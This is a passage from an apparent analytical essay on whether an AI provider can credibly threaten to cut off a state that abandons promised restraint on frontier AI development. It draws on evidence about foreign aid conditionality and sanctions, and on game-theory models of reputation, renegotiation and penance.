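| Protecting old loans | Countries that owe large debts | After it has written off the debts, or if it gives only grants |
| Strategic interest | Allies and countries that might join a rival | When the alliance or the rivalry ends |

### What the lending record shows

Many studies found that governments often failed to carry out the reforms they had promised. A government may do this even if it expects the donor to cut off aid, because the reform would hurt it more than losing the aid. Dollar and Svensson found in 2000 that the success of World Bank adjustment programmes depended on political conditions inside the borrowing country, which is consistent with this explanation. Whether donors carry out their threats is a separate question, and the evidence is what they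 paid after governments failed to comply.

Svensson tested this directly with data on 200 structural adjustment programmes. He found no correlation between whether a government carried out the agreed reforms and the share of the committed money it received during the period when the reforms were due.

We would expect this pattern if officials simply paid out whatever their agency had committed, and Svensson interprets it that way, though he calls the evidence preliminary. If donors were instead acting out of concern for the poor, as in his 2000 model, they would give more to a country that had refused to reform, because that country would be poorer. The data don't test this explanation cleanly, however, because the model describes how a donor divides its budget between countries, while the data show how much of a fixed commitment each country received. A donor could pay every commitment in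 full and still favour poorer countries when it made new ones. We also can't tell from the correlation whether donors keep paying because of budget pressure or because they want to protect old loans or reward allies.

Nancy Birdsall, Stijn Claessens and Ishac Diwan looked for signs of defensive lending in a 2003 study of 37 African countries from 1978 to 1998. They compared the quality of each country's policies with its net transfers, meaning the new loans and grants it received minus what it repaid. Policy quality made little difference. Donors transferred more to countries with heavy debts to international lenders such as the World Bank, even where policies were bad. Budget pressure alone does not explain this effect of debt, but altruism might, because heavily indebted countries may also have been in greater need. Governments that gave aid directly also transferred more to these countries,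 which suggests that some of them were helping African countries repay the international lenders.

Lenders have stopped paying more often than the Kenyan story suggests. Stephan Haggard found that of 30 programmes the International Monetary Fund ran between 1974 and 1984, only 14 were completed. Anna Ivanova and colleagues found that 56 percent of programmes from 1992 to 1998 were completed. A programme can end early because the government walks away or because the Fund withholds the next instalment, so the share of unfinished programmes overstates how often the Fund carried out a threat. Still, the Fund evidently did not keep paying every government regardless of what the government did. Many of these countries later returned for new programmes, so a government could reasonably expect a cutoff to be temporary.

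Kenya's donors fell into a cycle. Each year the government won promises of aid, then backtracked on reform and became more authoritarian. As the next donor meeting approached and the donors prepared their complaints, it made some concession, and they promised aid again. The donors threatened each time to withhold the next promise, but the government learned that it could satisfy them with a late gesture.

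### After the Cold War

The end of the Cold War offers a better test, because it changed one motive much more than the others. African countries were still poor and in debt, and aid agencies still had budgets to spend. But Western governments no longer had to fear that a recipient they cut off would turn to the Soviet Union.

Arthur Goldsmith had found that among 48 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, those that received more aid between 1975 and 1997 became slightly more democratic. In 2004 the political scientist Thad Dunning reanalysed the data, splitting the period at the end of 1986, as the Soviet Union was beginning to withdraw from the continent. He found no significant effect of aid on democracy up to 1986. The small positive effect came entirely from the years 1987 to 1997.

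Dunning argues that donors could not credibly make aid depend on democratic reform while they needed African allies. Once the Cold War ended and donors no longer needed those allies, recipients had reason to take the condition seriously. If concern for the poor or pressure to spend had been the main obstacle, the end of the Cold War should have made little difference, since neither went away.

The evidence is indirect because Dunning measured democracy in recipient countries, not whether donors carried out their threats. The Soviet collapse also removed a source of support for some authoritarian governments and discredited one-party rule, which could have led to reform even if Western donors had not changed their behavior. Donors may also have begun asking for democracy more often after the Cold War. The effect was small, so strategic interest was probably not the only obstacle to carrying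 out threats.

Two cutoffs from those years support Dunning's account. In November 1991, Kenya's donors met in Paris and withheld new aid for six months, demanding political and economic reform. Kenya had been a reliable Western ally, and its president, Daniel arap Moi, had resisted demands to legalise opposition parties. Within weeks, his government repealed the ban on them. Moi won the December 1992 election against a divided opposition. Kenyans had also been campaigning for the change, so the donors were not solely responsible for it, but they had shown that they were willing to withhold aid.

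In May 1992, donors suspended all but humanitarian aid to Malawi, whose president, Hastings Banda, had been a firm anti-communist. Malawians voted for multiparty politics in a 1993 referendum and voted Banda out in 1994. Banda, too, had faced strong opposition at home.

The two countries were no richer than in the 1980s, when donors had kept paying, but they had become less valuable as allies. Altruism seems to have played a smaller role in Malawi, where it influenced which aid the donors cut more than whether they cut any. Continuing humanitarian aid let them put pressure on the government while limiting the harm to its citizens. This option weakens the Samaritan's dilemma, but it works only when the donor can separate a government's benefits from those of its people.

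Cutting off aid once does not guarantee lasting compliance. Donors cut off aid to Kenya in 1991 and resumed it in 1993, and within a couple of years the government was again alternating between backsliding and concessions. Strategic interest explains the timing of the cutoff well, but not why donors kept accepting half-measures after the Cold War, when Kenya mattered less to them. Budget pressure and concern for the poor are both plausible reasons.

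### From donors to sellers

Svensson's mechanism depends on a donor that gives more when the recipient becomes poorer. A company that sells AI services has no such reason to be generous. If country A in the invented example refused to reform and earned 20 less, the company would not make up half the loss. It might sell less, because A could afford less. Concern for residents could still matter in a poor country, but it does little to explain why a company would keep making profitable sales to a prosperous state. The states most able to build frontier AI are unlikely to be among the poorest.

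The seller continues because it profits from doing so. Buchanan's active case allows for this motive, because it requires only that giving be better for the giver than refusing, whatever the recipient does. The provider in the worked example meets this condition.

The other motives for continuing aid could easily arise in an AI agreement too. A government agency that paid for a recipient's AI services out of an annual budget would face the same pressure to spend as Sida. A lender that had financed the recipient's data centres would want the recipient to keep earning enough to repay the loan. A government that needed the recipient as an ally, or feared that it would turn to a rival supplier, would be in much the same position as Western donors in Africa before 1987.

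Companies have also influenced aid decisions directly. Villanger recounts that when Ravi Kanbur represented the World Bank in Ghana, the Bank had to decide whether to release part of a loan. Private companies, Ghanaian and foreign, urged him to release it with little attention to the conditions, and the Bank released it. Some of the companies had contracts with the government and expected to be paid late if the Bank withheld the money.

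Villanger models how a recipient could create such pressure on purpose. The recipient has a power plant contract to award, and a company from the donor's country wants it. The recipient first decides whether to meet the donor's conditions, and the donor then decides whether to pay. Next, the company decides whether to place some new business at home or abroad, and finally the recipient awards the contract. If the donor has refused to pay, the company gets the contract only if it has punished the donor by placing that business abroad.

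In Villanger's model, a company whose contract is worth more to it than staying at home will go abroad if the donor refuses to pay. The donor foresees this and pays if it cares more about keeping the business than about enforcing its conditions. The recipient therefore ignores the conditions. When Villanger removes the company's influence from the model, the donor enforces its conditions and the recipient has to comply.

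Villanger assumes that the recipient does not care who builds the plant, so the recipient's threat to the company is itself only weakly credible. A company that offered the best price might win the contract even if it ignored the threat.

*Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (2004) suggests that companies already have a reason to oppose a cutoff, because they can lose their contracts with the recipient when the aid stops. A company selling AI services would have an even stronger reason, because the cutoff would end its own sales. The recipient would not need to threaten it or offer it another contract to gain its support.

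## Can future dealings make a costly cutoff worthwhile?

A provider that deals with a recipient only once gains nothing from a cutoff, because the recipient has already abandoned its restraint. If they deal with each other every year, a cutoff may restore that restraint, and later years of restraint can be worth more than the provider loses in the meantime.

### The provider's condition

Suppose the provider and the recipient repeat the worked example every period, with no fixed end. The provider threatens to respond to a breakout by withholding the benefit for *T* periods and then resuming supply. When supply resumes, the recipient returns to restraint because another breakout would bring another cutoff.

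During the cutoff the recipient has no reason for restraint, so the provider gets −1 in each period. Afterwards it gets 7. We can compare this changing stream of payoffs with a constant one by taking an average that gives earlier periods more weight. If the discount factor is δ, the periods of the cutoff have a combined weight of 1 − δ<sup>T</sup>, and all later periods have a combined weight of δ<sup>T</sup>. The cutoff is therefore worth, as a per-period average,

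−1 × (1 − δ<sup>T</sup>) + 7 × δ<sup>T</sup> = −1 + 8δ<sup>T</sup>.

If the provider gives in and the recipient never restrains itself again, the provider gets 2 forever. The cutoff is worthwhile when −1 + 8δ<sup>T</sup> is at least 2, which requires δ<sup>T</sup> to be at least 0.375.

| Length of cutoff | Lowest discount factor at which it pays | Average value at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
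| 1 period | 0.38 | 6.20 |
| 2 periods | 0.61 | 5.48 |
| 4 periods | 0.78 | 4.25 |
| 9 periods | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| 10 periods | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| Permanent | None | −1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a four-period cutoff is also enough to deter this recipient, even if it starts one period late. The recipient would gain 3 at once from a breach but then lose 1 in each of the four periods, a loss worth about 3.1 at the time of the breach.

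A provider with a discount factor of 0.78 would want 28 percent interest to wait a year for its money. If a period is a year, most governments and large companies are probably more patient than that. But the longer the cutoff, the harder it is to believe. At 0.9 the provider would sit through nine periods but not ten, and it would never carry out a permanent cutoff, which gives it nothing to wait for. The temptation to give in alone is strongest at the start, since every period that passes brings the renewed restraint closer. (Both sides might still prefer to forgive the breach by mutual consent, which is a separate difficulty.)

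The 0.375 is the provider's loss from a cutoff (3) divided by the sum of that loss and the value of restraint to the provider (5). If the provider had built a data centre for this recipient and could find no other customer, as in the earlier example, its loss would rise to 6, and a four-period cutoff would require a discount factor of at least 0.86.

### If giving in does not end restraint for ever

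The calculation assumes that the recipient never restrains itself again once the provider gives in, which is the worst case for giving in. This assumption has some basis, because a recipient that has seen the provider give in may expect it to do so every time, and breakout then brings the recipient 7 per period instead of 4. But recipients can change course, since a new government may want better relations or the frontier project may cost more than it is worth.

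If the recipient would return to restraint on its own after *M* periods, giving in is worth 2 + 5δ<sup>M</sup>. At a discount factor of 0.9, a four-period cutoff is worthwhile only if the recipient would otherwise take at least eight periods to return. If it would return within four periods without a cutoff, the cutoff is never worthwhile, however patient the provider is.

The cutoff might also fail, with the recipient continuing its breakout after the four periods. If the provider would then resume supply anyway, the cutoff needs about a 31 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. The same arithmetic applies if the recipient returns to restraint but that restraint has lost value. A state that has trained a frontier model cannot unlearn how, so its promise to stop there may be worth much less than its original promise not to start. In the example, renewed restraint must be worth at least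 1.6, compared with 5 originally, to justify the cutoff. Assuming that it will be worth that much seems to me the most doubtful step in applying the repeated game to AI, where one breakout may do most of the damage.

### Leaders who expect to leave office

Leaders who care only about what happens while they hold office discount the future more heavily. If they have a one in five chance of losing office in each period, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A four-period cutoff is then worth about 1.15 per period to them, less than the 2 they get from giving in. The cutoff is worth less than giving in whenever the chance of losing office is above about 13 percent per period.

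A cutoff is even harder to make worthwhile when leaders serve a fixed term. At a discount factor of 0.9, a leader needs at least eight periods left in office, counting the current one, for a four-period cutoff to be worthwhile. If a period is a year, an American president would have to be starting the first of two full terms and be sure of winning the second.

Shorter cutoffs suit such leaders better, because a one-period suspension is worthwhile even if they have only two periods left. But it deters this recipient only if the provider starts it in the period of the breach, before the recipient has enjoyed the benefit and the breakout together. Fast detection therefore matters more to a provider whose leaders change often. A ministry or company that expects to outlast its current leaders may also give future dealings more weight than they do, if those leaders let it decide.

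### Sanctions that hurt both sides

Repeated dealings make a costly cutoff possible but not certain. Eaton and Engers (1990), in the working-paper version of *Sanctions*, study a "sender" that wants something from a "target" and can hurt it only by also hurting itself. They confirm that a patient enough sender will bear any finite cost for a limited time in return for lasting compliance. But the same game has another equilibrium with no sanctions and no compliance. If the target expects the sender never to impose sanctions, and the sender expects the target never to comply, neither has a reason to change.

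To get a more definite answer, Eaton and Engers let the two sides take turns. They also concentrate on equilibria in which each side responds only to things that still affect payoffs, so neither punishes the other for old offences. The threat then no longer depends on the target remembering that the sender once gave in. A round runs as follows:

1. The sender sees what the target is currently doing and sets the least compliance it will accept. If the target's conduct falls short, sanctions start at once.
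2. In the next period, the target sees this demand and chooses its conduct. Sanctions apply if it falls short and stop if it complies.
3. The sender sees the new conduct and may change its demand.

With the automatic link in the second step, the threat alone can be enough to obtain concessions. Without it, sanctions last for the period whatever the target does, and the sender can obtain concessions only by imposing sanctions from time to time. Eaton and Engers give the Jackson Amendment, an American law that tied favourable trade terms to free emigration, as an example of such a link. The sender needs to bind itself only until its next turn, which may come very soon.

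How much the sender obtains depends on the two sides' relative "toughness", as the published article, *Sanctions* (Eaton and Engers 1992), calls it. A side is tougher if it is more patient and suffers less from the sanctions. In one example from the working paper, as compliance rises from 0 (no concessions) to 1 (full compliance), the sender's loss from sanctions rises from 0.5 to 1 and the target's falls from 1 to 0.5. When both sides are very patient, and equally so, compliance can settle at 0.5, where each would lose 0.75 from sanctions. If the sender's loss were 0.2 lower at every level of compliance, compliance would rise to 0.7.

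A provider can therefore gain by reducing its own losses, even if the cutoff hurts the recipient no more than before. Increasing the harm to the recipient is less reliable. The example has a second equilibrium, in which the target complies fully. The target loses 1 by complying fully, exactly what it would lose from the sanctions if it conceded nothing. It would refuse a slightly smaller demand, because meeting it would only lead the sender to ask for everything again. The sender therefore gains nothing by asking for less, and it rejects partial offers.

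If the sanctions hurt the target slightly more, it would accept the smaller demand to escape them. The sender would then have less reason to hold out for full compliance, so it would settle for partial offers too. The equilibrium with full compliance would disappear, and compliance would fall to about half. A sender can therefore extract more with a milder sanction than with a harsher one, but it may not, because the milder sanction also permits the equilibrium at one half. The equilibrium with full compliance also disappears if the two sides know when their dealings will end.

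A state could also restrain its AI development by degrees, for instance by limiting the computing power it uses to train models. A provider that can suspend some services might then obtain as much restraint as one that threatens to withdraw them all, and lose less if it has to carry out its threat.

Eaton and Engers separately analyze a single irreversible concession, such as releasing a hostage. Dismantling a frontier AI project might be comparable. If the sender can vary the severity of its sanctions, the target concedes only if some sanction meets two requirements. It must be harsh enough that the target would rather concede than endure it forever, and it must harm the sender little enough that the sender would accept one period of it to obtain the concession in the next. Even then, the target may hold out until the sanctions begin.

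### Making an example of one recipient

A cutoff may also influence other recipients, which could make it worthwhile even if the first one never returns to restraint. The logic of subgame perfection seems to rule this out, although the idea is intuitive. Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) describes a chain store facing a series of possible competitors. Each in turn decides whether to enter the chain's market, and the chain can accept the newcomer or start a price war that hurts them both. Fighting the early entrants ought to deter the remaining competitors.

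A provider with 20 recipients is in the same position as the chain store in Selten's game. When the last recipient breaks the terms, the provider has no one left to deter, so it gives in. Cutting off the nineteenth recipient would not change that outcome, so the provider has no reason to do it either, and the recipient knows this. The same reasoning applies to each earlier recipient, so all 20 break the terms and the provider never cuts anyone off. Selten did not expect well-informed people to behave this way, so he called the result a paradox and looked for an explanation in the limits of human rationality.

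Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found an explanation in which everyone is rational. In their model, competitors see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning it would rather fight than give in. A recipient could easily have the same doubt about a provider, because it may not know how much the provider fears supplying a violator. If that fear is strong enough, a cutoff is the provider's best response even in a single round.

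An ordinary provider then has a reason to imitate a tough one. If it gives in once, everyone learns that it is ordinary, and all later recipients break out. A cutoff lowers its payoff by 3 now but keeps later recipients unsure of its type, and each one that shows restraint as a result is worth 5 to it. Recipients foresee this and show restraint, so the provider rarely has to cut anyone off until few recipients are left.

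The worked example fits Kreps and Wilson's model once its payoffs are rescaled. A recipient shows restraint if the chance that the provider is tough exceeds 0.75<sup>n</sup>, where *n* is the number of recipients that have yet to choose, including itself. With one recipient left, that chance must exceed 75 percent, as in the one-round game. A chance of 10 percent is enough with nine left, and 0.1 percent is enough with 25 left. The provider's discount factor from one encounter to the next must also exceed 0.375, the same threshold as for a one-period cutoff.

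Milgrom and Roberts (1982) similarly concluded in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a price war that loses money by itself can be rational against early competitors if it deters later ones. Paul Milgrom also pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that deterrence can work even if every competitor knows the chain is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

An AI agreement may have too few recipients for a very slight chance that the provider is tough to deter them. If only five states are worth paying for restraint and each chooses once, the initial chance must be about 24 percent. Repeated choices by the same recipient count the same as choices by new recipients, so they lower the chance required. But a recipient that chooses repeatedly may want a reputation too. If the provider is also unsure how much the recipient would endure, Kreps and Wilson find that the two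 can enter a game of chicken, in which each accepts losses in the hope that the other will give way first.

Recipients may also learn about the provider from sources other than its conduct. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) adds news about the chain's true type in every period. A long future makes a reputation more valuable, but it also allows more time for news to expose a weak chain that is pretending to be tough. Which effect is larger depends on how informative the news is and how much a fight costs. If a fight costs more than a certain amount, a competitor that starts with enough doubt that the chain is tough will enter however long the future is. Company accounts and public debates could provide such news about an AI provider, especially one whose dependence on a recipient's payments is easy to see.

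### Do governments learn from earlier threats?

Evidence from economic sanctions gives this theory some support. Peterson, in *Sending a Message* (2013), examined US threats of sanctions between 1971 and 2000. He found strong evidence that threatened governments were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down when another government resisted, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions on another government that resisted.

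These are correlations, and backing down may have coincided with other signs of weakness, such as opposition from American exporters. Still, the difference between the two results suggests that a cutoff may be worth carrying out mainly because it avoids the damage from an empty threat. A provider that doubts it will follow through might do better not to threaten.

In the doctoral dissertation *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, Kleinberg (2008) also tested whether a state's record of carrying out its threats makes later ones more effective, and concluded that states should care about their reputations. She describes how, in the early 1990s, the United States repeatedly threatened to withdraw China's normal trade terms unless human rights improved. China did not yield, and the United States never withdrew them. A business group had estimated that withdrawal could eliminate 100,000 American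 jobs, and in 1994 President Clinton dropped the condition.

Imposing sanctions can also make a country look weak if they do little harm. A London School of Economics blog post, *The US is more likely to impose sanctions on countries that have poor allies*, reports that American policymakers hesitate when a target could easily withstand the sanctions, since others might conclude that the United States cannot punish defiance. A provider would have the same reason to hesitate if its recipient had a rival supplier ready to step in.

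Other scholars doubt that reputations carry over from one case to another. The political scientist Todd Sechser has found that following through on threats brings few reputational benefits and does considerable damage to reputation. *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), an article in War on the Rocks, reports that the Russian editor Fyodor Lukyanov rejected the suggestion that President Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 had encouraged Russia to invade Ukraine, saying the two crises "had nothing to do with one another". Harvey and Mitton's *Fighting for Credibility* describes disputes over whether reputations transfer between leaders, opponents, regions, issues and periods.

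Kreps and Wilson's chain is either strong or weak in every market, so competitors can learn from its conduct in one what to expect in the next. A government may be firm with a rival but lenient with an ally that hosts its military bases, and the ally would then learn little from seeing the rival cut off. It could learn more from how the government treated another ally under the same agreement, where the breach and the government's losses were similar. Peterson's evidence concerns economic penalties, so it is closer to an AI cutoff than the military crises are, but his cases also differ in what the United States wanted and what it stood to lose.

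### A name for firmness or a name for reliability

A provider also needs recipients to believe that it will keep supplying them if they comply. In the one-round example, a recipient that is sure of supply after restraint keeps its promise only if the chance *q* of a cutoff after a breakout exceeds three-quarters. If it also sees a chance *f* of a cutoff despite restraint, *q* has to be higher by the same amount:

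*q* − *f* > 0.75.

The threat deters a recipient only to the extent that keeping its word lowers its chance of being cut off. A provider that always punishes a breach still fails to deter breaches if it would also cut off one in four recipients that had kept their word.

When everyone can see whether a breach has occurred, a provider can be both firm with violators and reliable toward compliant recipients, because each cutoff follows the published terms. These aims conflict when the evidence is unclear. For example, a provider that waits for strong evidence might cut off 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of compliant recipients. If it acted on weaker evidence, it might cut off 98 percent of violators but also 25 percent of compliant recipients. The difference between the two rates would fall from 85 to 73 percentage points, and the threat would no longer deter violations.

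The record of American coercion suggests that power and firmness are not always enough. Matthew Cebul and his co-authors cite Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's review of 15 prominent American attempts at coercion, which found no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. One possible explanation is that the targeted governments doubted the United States would leave them alone after they complied, though some may have valued what they were asked to give up more than they feared the punishment.

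Ordinary customers, who have made no promise of restraint, may care only about reliability. Suppose a four-period cutoff drives some of them away permanently. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cutoff remains worthwhile only if the provider loses less than about 2.25 in profit per period from their departure. If each customer brings a profit of 2 per period, the cutoff is worthwhile if one leaves but not if two do.

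A company cannot protect its reputation for reliability by itself, because its government can order it to restrict access even when customers have kept to their terms, as happened with Claude Fable 5. A state considering an American company's offer of AI services would also have to judge the reliability of the United States.

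## What if both sides would rather forgive the breach?

After a breach, the provider in the worked example prefers a four-period cutoff to giving in while the breakout continues. But the recipient could offer to return to restraint at once if the provider overlooks the breach, and both would gain from that deal. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cutoff is worth an average of 4.25 per period to the provider and about 3.66 to the recipient. An immediate return to cooperation would give the provider 7 per period and the recipient 4.

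A recipient that expects this deal has no reason to keep its promise. It can break the promise, collect 7 for a period, apologise, and do the same again once the provider has forgiven it. Subgame perfection does not prevent this, because it requires only that neither player can gain by departing from the plan alone, and here the two depart from it together.

### Farrell and Maskin's test

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players will carry out a punishment that hurts both of them if they can meet and agree on something better. Suppose two players threaten never to cooperate again if either cheats. The threat deters cheating only if both believe it. But players who think they can cooperate will still think so after one has cheated once, and the victim may well propose that they carry on as before.

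Farrell and Maskin turn this objection into a test that compares a plan's continuations, their term for what the plan prescribes from each point onwards. In the worked example, normal cooperation is one continuation and the start of a cutoff is another. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it has no continuation that both players would give up for another continuation of the same plan. The four-period cutoff fails because, at its start, both players would rather be back in normal cooperation.

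Farrell and Maskin let past play determine what happens next only where at least one player would object to a change. This is a compromise between two extremes. If players always ignored the past, no threat could work, because nobody would respond to a breach. Under subgame perfection, past play can lead players into an outcome that they all dislike and could leave by agreement.

The test is weak in that it compares a plan only with itself. Every game has at least one equilibrium that passes, in which the players repeat the one-round outcome whatever has happened before. In the worked example, this means the recipient breaks out in every period and the provider always supplies it, so there is no punishment to renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin prefer a stronger test, which also compares the plan with other plans that pass the weak one. In some games, no equilibrium passes this stronger test.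 Permanent breakout does pass it, because it gives the recipient 7, the most it can get, so the recipient would never agree to switch to another plan.

### What the punisher has to receive

Farrell and Maskin's first theorem describes which payoffs can survive renegotiation in a game with two players. Let *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> be the players' average payoffs under cooperation, each higher than the player could guarantee itself without the other's help. For any pair of actions *a*, let *g<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) be what player *i* gets, and let *c<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) be the most that player *i* could get by changing its own action while the other player's stays the same. To punish player *i*, the players need a pair of actions *a<sup>i</sup>* that meets two conditions, where *j* is the other player:

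*c<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sup>i</sup>*) < *v<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>j</sub>*(*a<sup>i</sup>*) ≥ *v<sub>j</sub>*.

The first condition means that the offender does worse than under cooperation even if it plays its best response to the punishment. The second means that the punisher does at least as well as under cooperation, so it has no reason to forgive. If such a pair exists for each player, and both players are patient enough, some weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium has the payoffs *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>. If either player lacks such a pair, even with "<" relaxed to "≤", no equilibrium with those payoffs is weakly renegotiation-proof at any discount factor.

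The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. In Farrell and Maskin's version, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 1 has cheated, the players can punish it by having it cooperate for a while as player 2 cheats. Player 2 gets 3 in each of these periods, more than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation, so it doesn't want to end the punishment early. Player 1 gets −1 and could get up to 0 by resisting, but it accepts the punishment because cooperation resumes afterwards.

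Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, credit the economist Eric van Damme with showing that players in this game can cooperate at the same discount factors whether or not they can renegotiate. With these payoffs, that means a discount factor of one-third or more.

Price competition is less favourable to cooperation. When two firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheaper one, the firms would together earn most by charging the monopoly price and dividing the profit. If one firm breaks this agreement, the other has to punish it while still earning a good profit. But if the punisher sets any fixed price that earns a profit, the offender can charge slightly less and take nearly all of that profit. The punisher can reduce this danger by varying its price at random. Even then, Farrell and Maskin find, the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if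 each gets at least about 32 percent of it. In a variant of stone-scissors-paper, the players can sustain only the outcome they would reach in a single round.

Part of the theorem's proof contained an error that economists found decades later. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, showed that one step assumes the players can coordinate their random choices, although in the model they randomise independently. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in the published note of the same name, give a correct proof with slightly more demanding conditions. The error affects only the claim that the two conditions are enough, and not the claim that matters most for a costly cutoff, which is that cooperation fails without them.

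### Why full restraint fails

Suppose the provider and the recipient in the worked example want full restraint and uninterrupted supply, worth 7 to the provider and 4 to the recipient. The theorem requires a punishment that gives the provider at least 7 and prevents the recipient from getting more than 4 by resisting. The provider gets 7 only by supplying a recipient that shows restraint, so the punishment cannot include a cutoff. But while the provider keeps supplying, the recipient can get 7 by breaking out. No punishment satisfies both conditions, so full restraint fails the test however patient the two sides are.

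In the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher profits by defecting while the offender cooperates. The provider can't profit from punishing, because withholding the service lowers its payoff by 3 whatever the recipient does.

Some restraint can still be sustained if the provider accepts a lower average payoff in normal times. Suppose it supplies the recipient throughout and accepts a breakout in two of every three periods, so that it averages about 3.7 and the recipient about 6. If the recipient breaks out when it owes restraint, it must then show restraint for one period without the service. The provider gets 4 in that period, slightly more than its usual average, so it won't agree to skip the punishment. At a discount factor of 0.9, such an arrangement can pass the test.

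The provider can obtain more restraint if it can withdraw only part of the service. Let *p* be the share of periods in which it tolerates a breakout, so that it averages 7 − 5*p* and the recipient averages 4 + 3*p*. Let *x* be the share of the service that it withdraws as a punishment, with gains and losses in proportion. If the recipient shows restraint during the punishment, the provider gets 7 − 3*x*. If the recipient resists by breaking out again, it gets 7 − 4*x*. The two conditions become

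7 − 3*x* ≥ 7 − 5*p* and 7 − 4*x* ≤ 4 + 3*p*.

The first condition caps *x* at 5*p*/3, and the second requires *x* to be at least 3(1 − *p*)/4. Both can hold only if *p* is at least 9/29, or about 31 percent. The provider can therefore average at most about 5.4, compared with 7 under full restraint.

### Paying the provider to keep the service off

The recipient could instead make the punishment worth the provider's while. Game theorists call this penance: the offender bears a cost that benefits the punisher, and then cooperation resumes. In the worked example it could run as follows:

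1. The recipient breaks out and enjoys the service for one more period before the provider reacts.
2. The provider stops the service. The recipient returns to restraint without it and pays the provider a fine.
3. The service resumes. If the recipient refused to do its penance, the service stays off and the recipient faces the same terms in the next period.

During penance, the provider gets 4 from the recipient's restraint, plus the fine. Forgiving the breach would give it 7, so the fine must be at least 3, which is what the provider loses from the cutoff. The value of restraint doesn't affect the minimum fine, because the recipient restrains itself in either case. If restraint were worth only 2 to the provider after a breach, instead of 5, the fine would still have to be at least 3.

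The recipient must also be willing to pay. With a fine of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, its options are:

| Recipient's choice | Payoff now | Average payoff from the next period on | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Break out during normal cooperation | 7 | 3.3 | 3.67 |
| Accept penance | −3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Refuse penance once, then accept it | 3 | 3.3 | 3.27 |

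These averages give the current period a weight of 0.1 and all later periods together a weight of 0.9. Accepting penance, for instance, is worth 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.3. The recipient would rather accept penance than put it off, and would rather keep cooperating than breach, so one period of penance is enough.

The fine is needed mainly to keep the provider from forgiving the breach. Without it, the provider would get only 4 during penance and would rather forgive. A single period of restraint without the service would deter this recipient even with no fine, since a breakout would then be worth 3.94 on average, just below 4.

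At this discount factor the recipient would pay up to 6, and the fine would still work if only 3 of that reached the provider. Less can be wasted if the provider has more to lose. With an idle data centre, as in the earlier example, the provider would need to receive the full 6.

The recipient also has to be patient, because it pays the fine now to get the service back later. With a fine of 3, it accepts penance only if its discount factor is at least 0.86. A leader whose discount factor would be 0.9 without the risk of losing office, but who has a one in five chance of losing it each period, would refuse. That leader would do better to continue the breakout and leave any settlement to a successor.

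### Why the service has to stop

The provider could give the recipient one chance to pay a fine before interrupting the service, and would lose nothing by leaving the service on while the recipient paid. This works only if the provider would stop the service after a refusal. Otherwise the recipient could keep the money, break out again and get 7, which is more than it gets from cooperation. Kenya's donors gave up this leverage when they accepted a late gesture from the government and promised more aid.

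During penance, the provider has an incentive to take the fine and restore the service at once. It would then get 10 for the period (7 from normal cooperation and 3 from the fine) instead of the 7 it gets by keeping the service off. Under Farrell and Maskin's solution, if the provider cheats during the recipient's punishment, that punishment ends immediately and the provider's begins.

In the worked example, the recipient could punish the provider for resuming early by breaking out for one period while the provider goes on supplying it. The provider would then get 2 instead of 7, so by resuming early it would gain 3 at once and lose 5 a period later, worth 4.5 at a discount factor of 0.9. The same penalty keeps the provider from giving in if the recipient refuses to do penance, because restoring the service would get it 2 instead of −1, again a gain of 3 followed by a loss worth 4.5. The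 two sides would not agree to waive the penalty, because the recipient gets 7 from it.

With this last piece, full restraint passes the test, because at no point would both sides prefer to switch to another part of the plan. But allowing a breakout to punish an overly lenient provider would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement, so the recipient would need another way to penalize the provider.

### Trust after a breach

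So far, forgiveness has been worth 7 to the provider because the provider believes the recipient's new promise. The economist Matthew Rabin questions this assumption in *Reneging and Renegotiation*. In his model, if a player cheats early in the game, others are likely to distrust its later promises. This makes much more cooperation possible in some games than Farrell and Maskin's approach allows. In other games it rules out efficient equilibria, even when the players are almost perfectly patient.

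Both effects could arise in the worked example. Suppose that after a breach the provider believes a forgiven recipient will keep its word with probability *r* and will otherwise continue its breakout permanently. Forgiveness is then worth 2 + 5*r*. A four-period cutoff that is sure to restore restraint is worth 4.25, so when *r* is below 0.45 the provider prefers the cutoff, and its distrust makes the threat credible without a fine.

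This works only if the provider can come to trust the recipient again after the cutoff. If it expects another breakout regardless, it gains nothing by waiting and does better to keep supplying. Distrust therefore helps the provider most when the recipient can earn back the provider's trust, for example by dismantling equipment or admitting inspectors while the service is off. A change of government in the recipient state could weaken the threat, because the new leaders might persuade the provider that the old ones were to blame.

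### Punishing an offer to forgive

Farrell and Maskin assume that players will switch whenever both would gain from it, without modelling how they reach the decision. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014) models this decision. At the end of each period, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan, which takes effect if the other player accepts.

Players may never make an offer that would benefit them both if they expect the one who rejects it to be rewarded and the one who made it to be punished. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to bribery. A bribe may suit both the person who offers it and the person who takes it, but someone who refuses and exposes it may be rewarded and the briber punished.

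An example with invented payoffs shows how this could keep a cutoff in place. Suppose the two sides are partway through a punishment, and the recipient proposes to end it.

| | Provider's average | Recipient's average |
|---|---|---|
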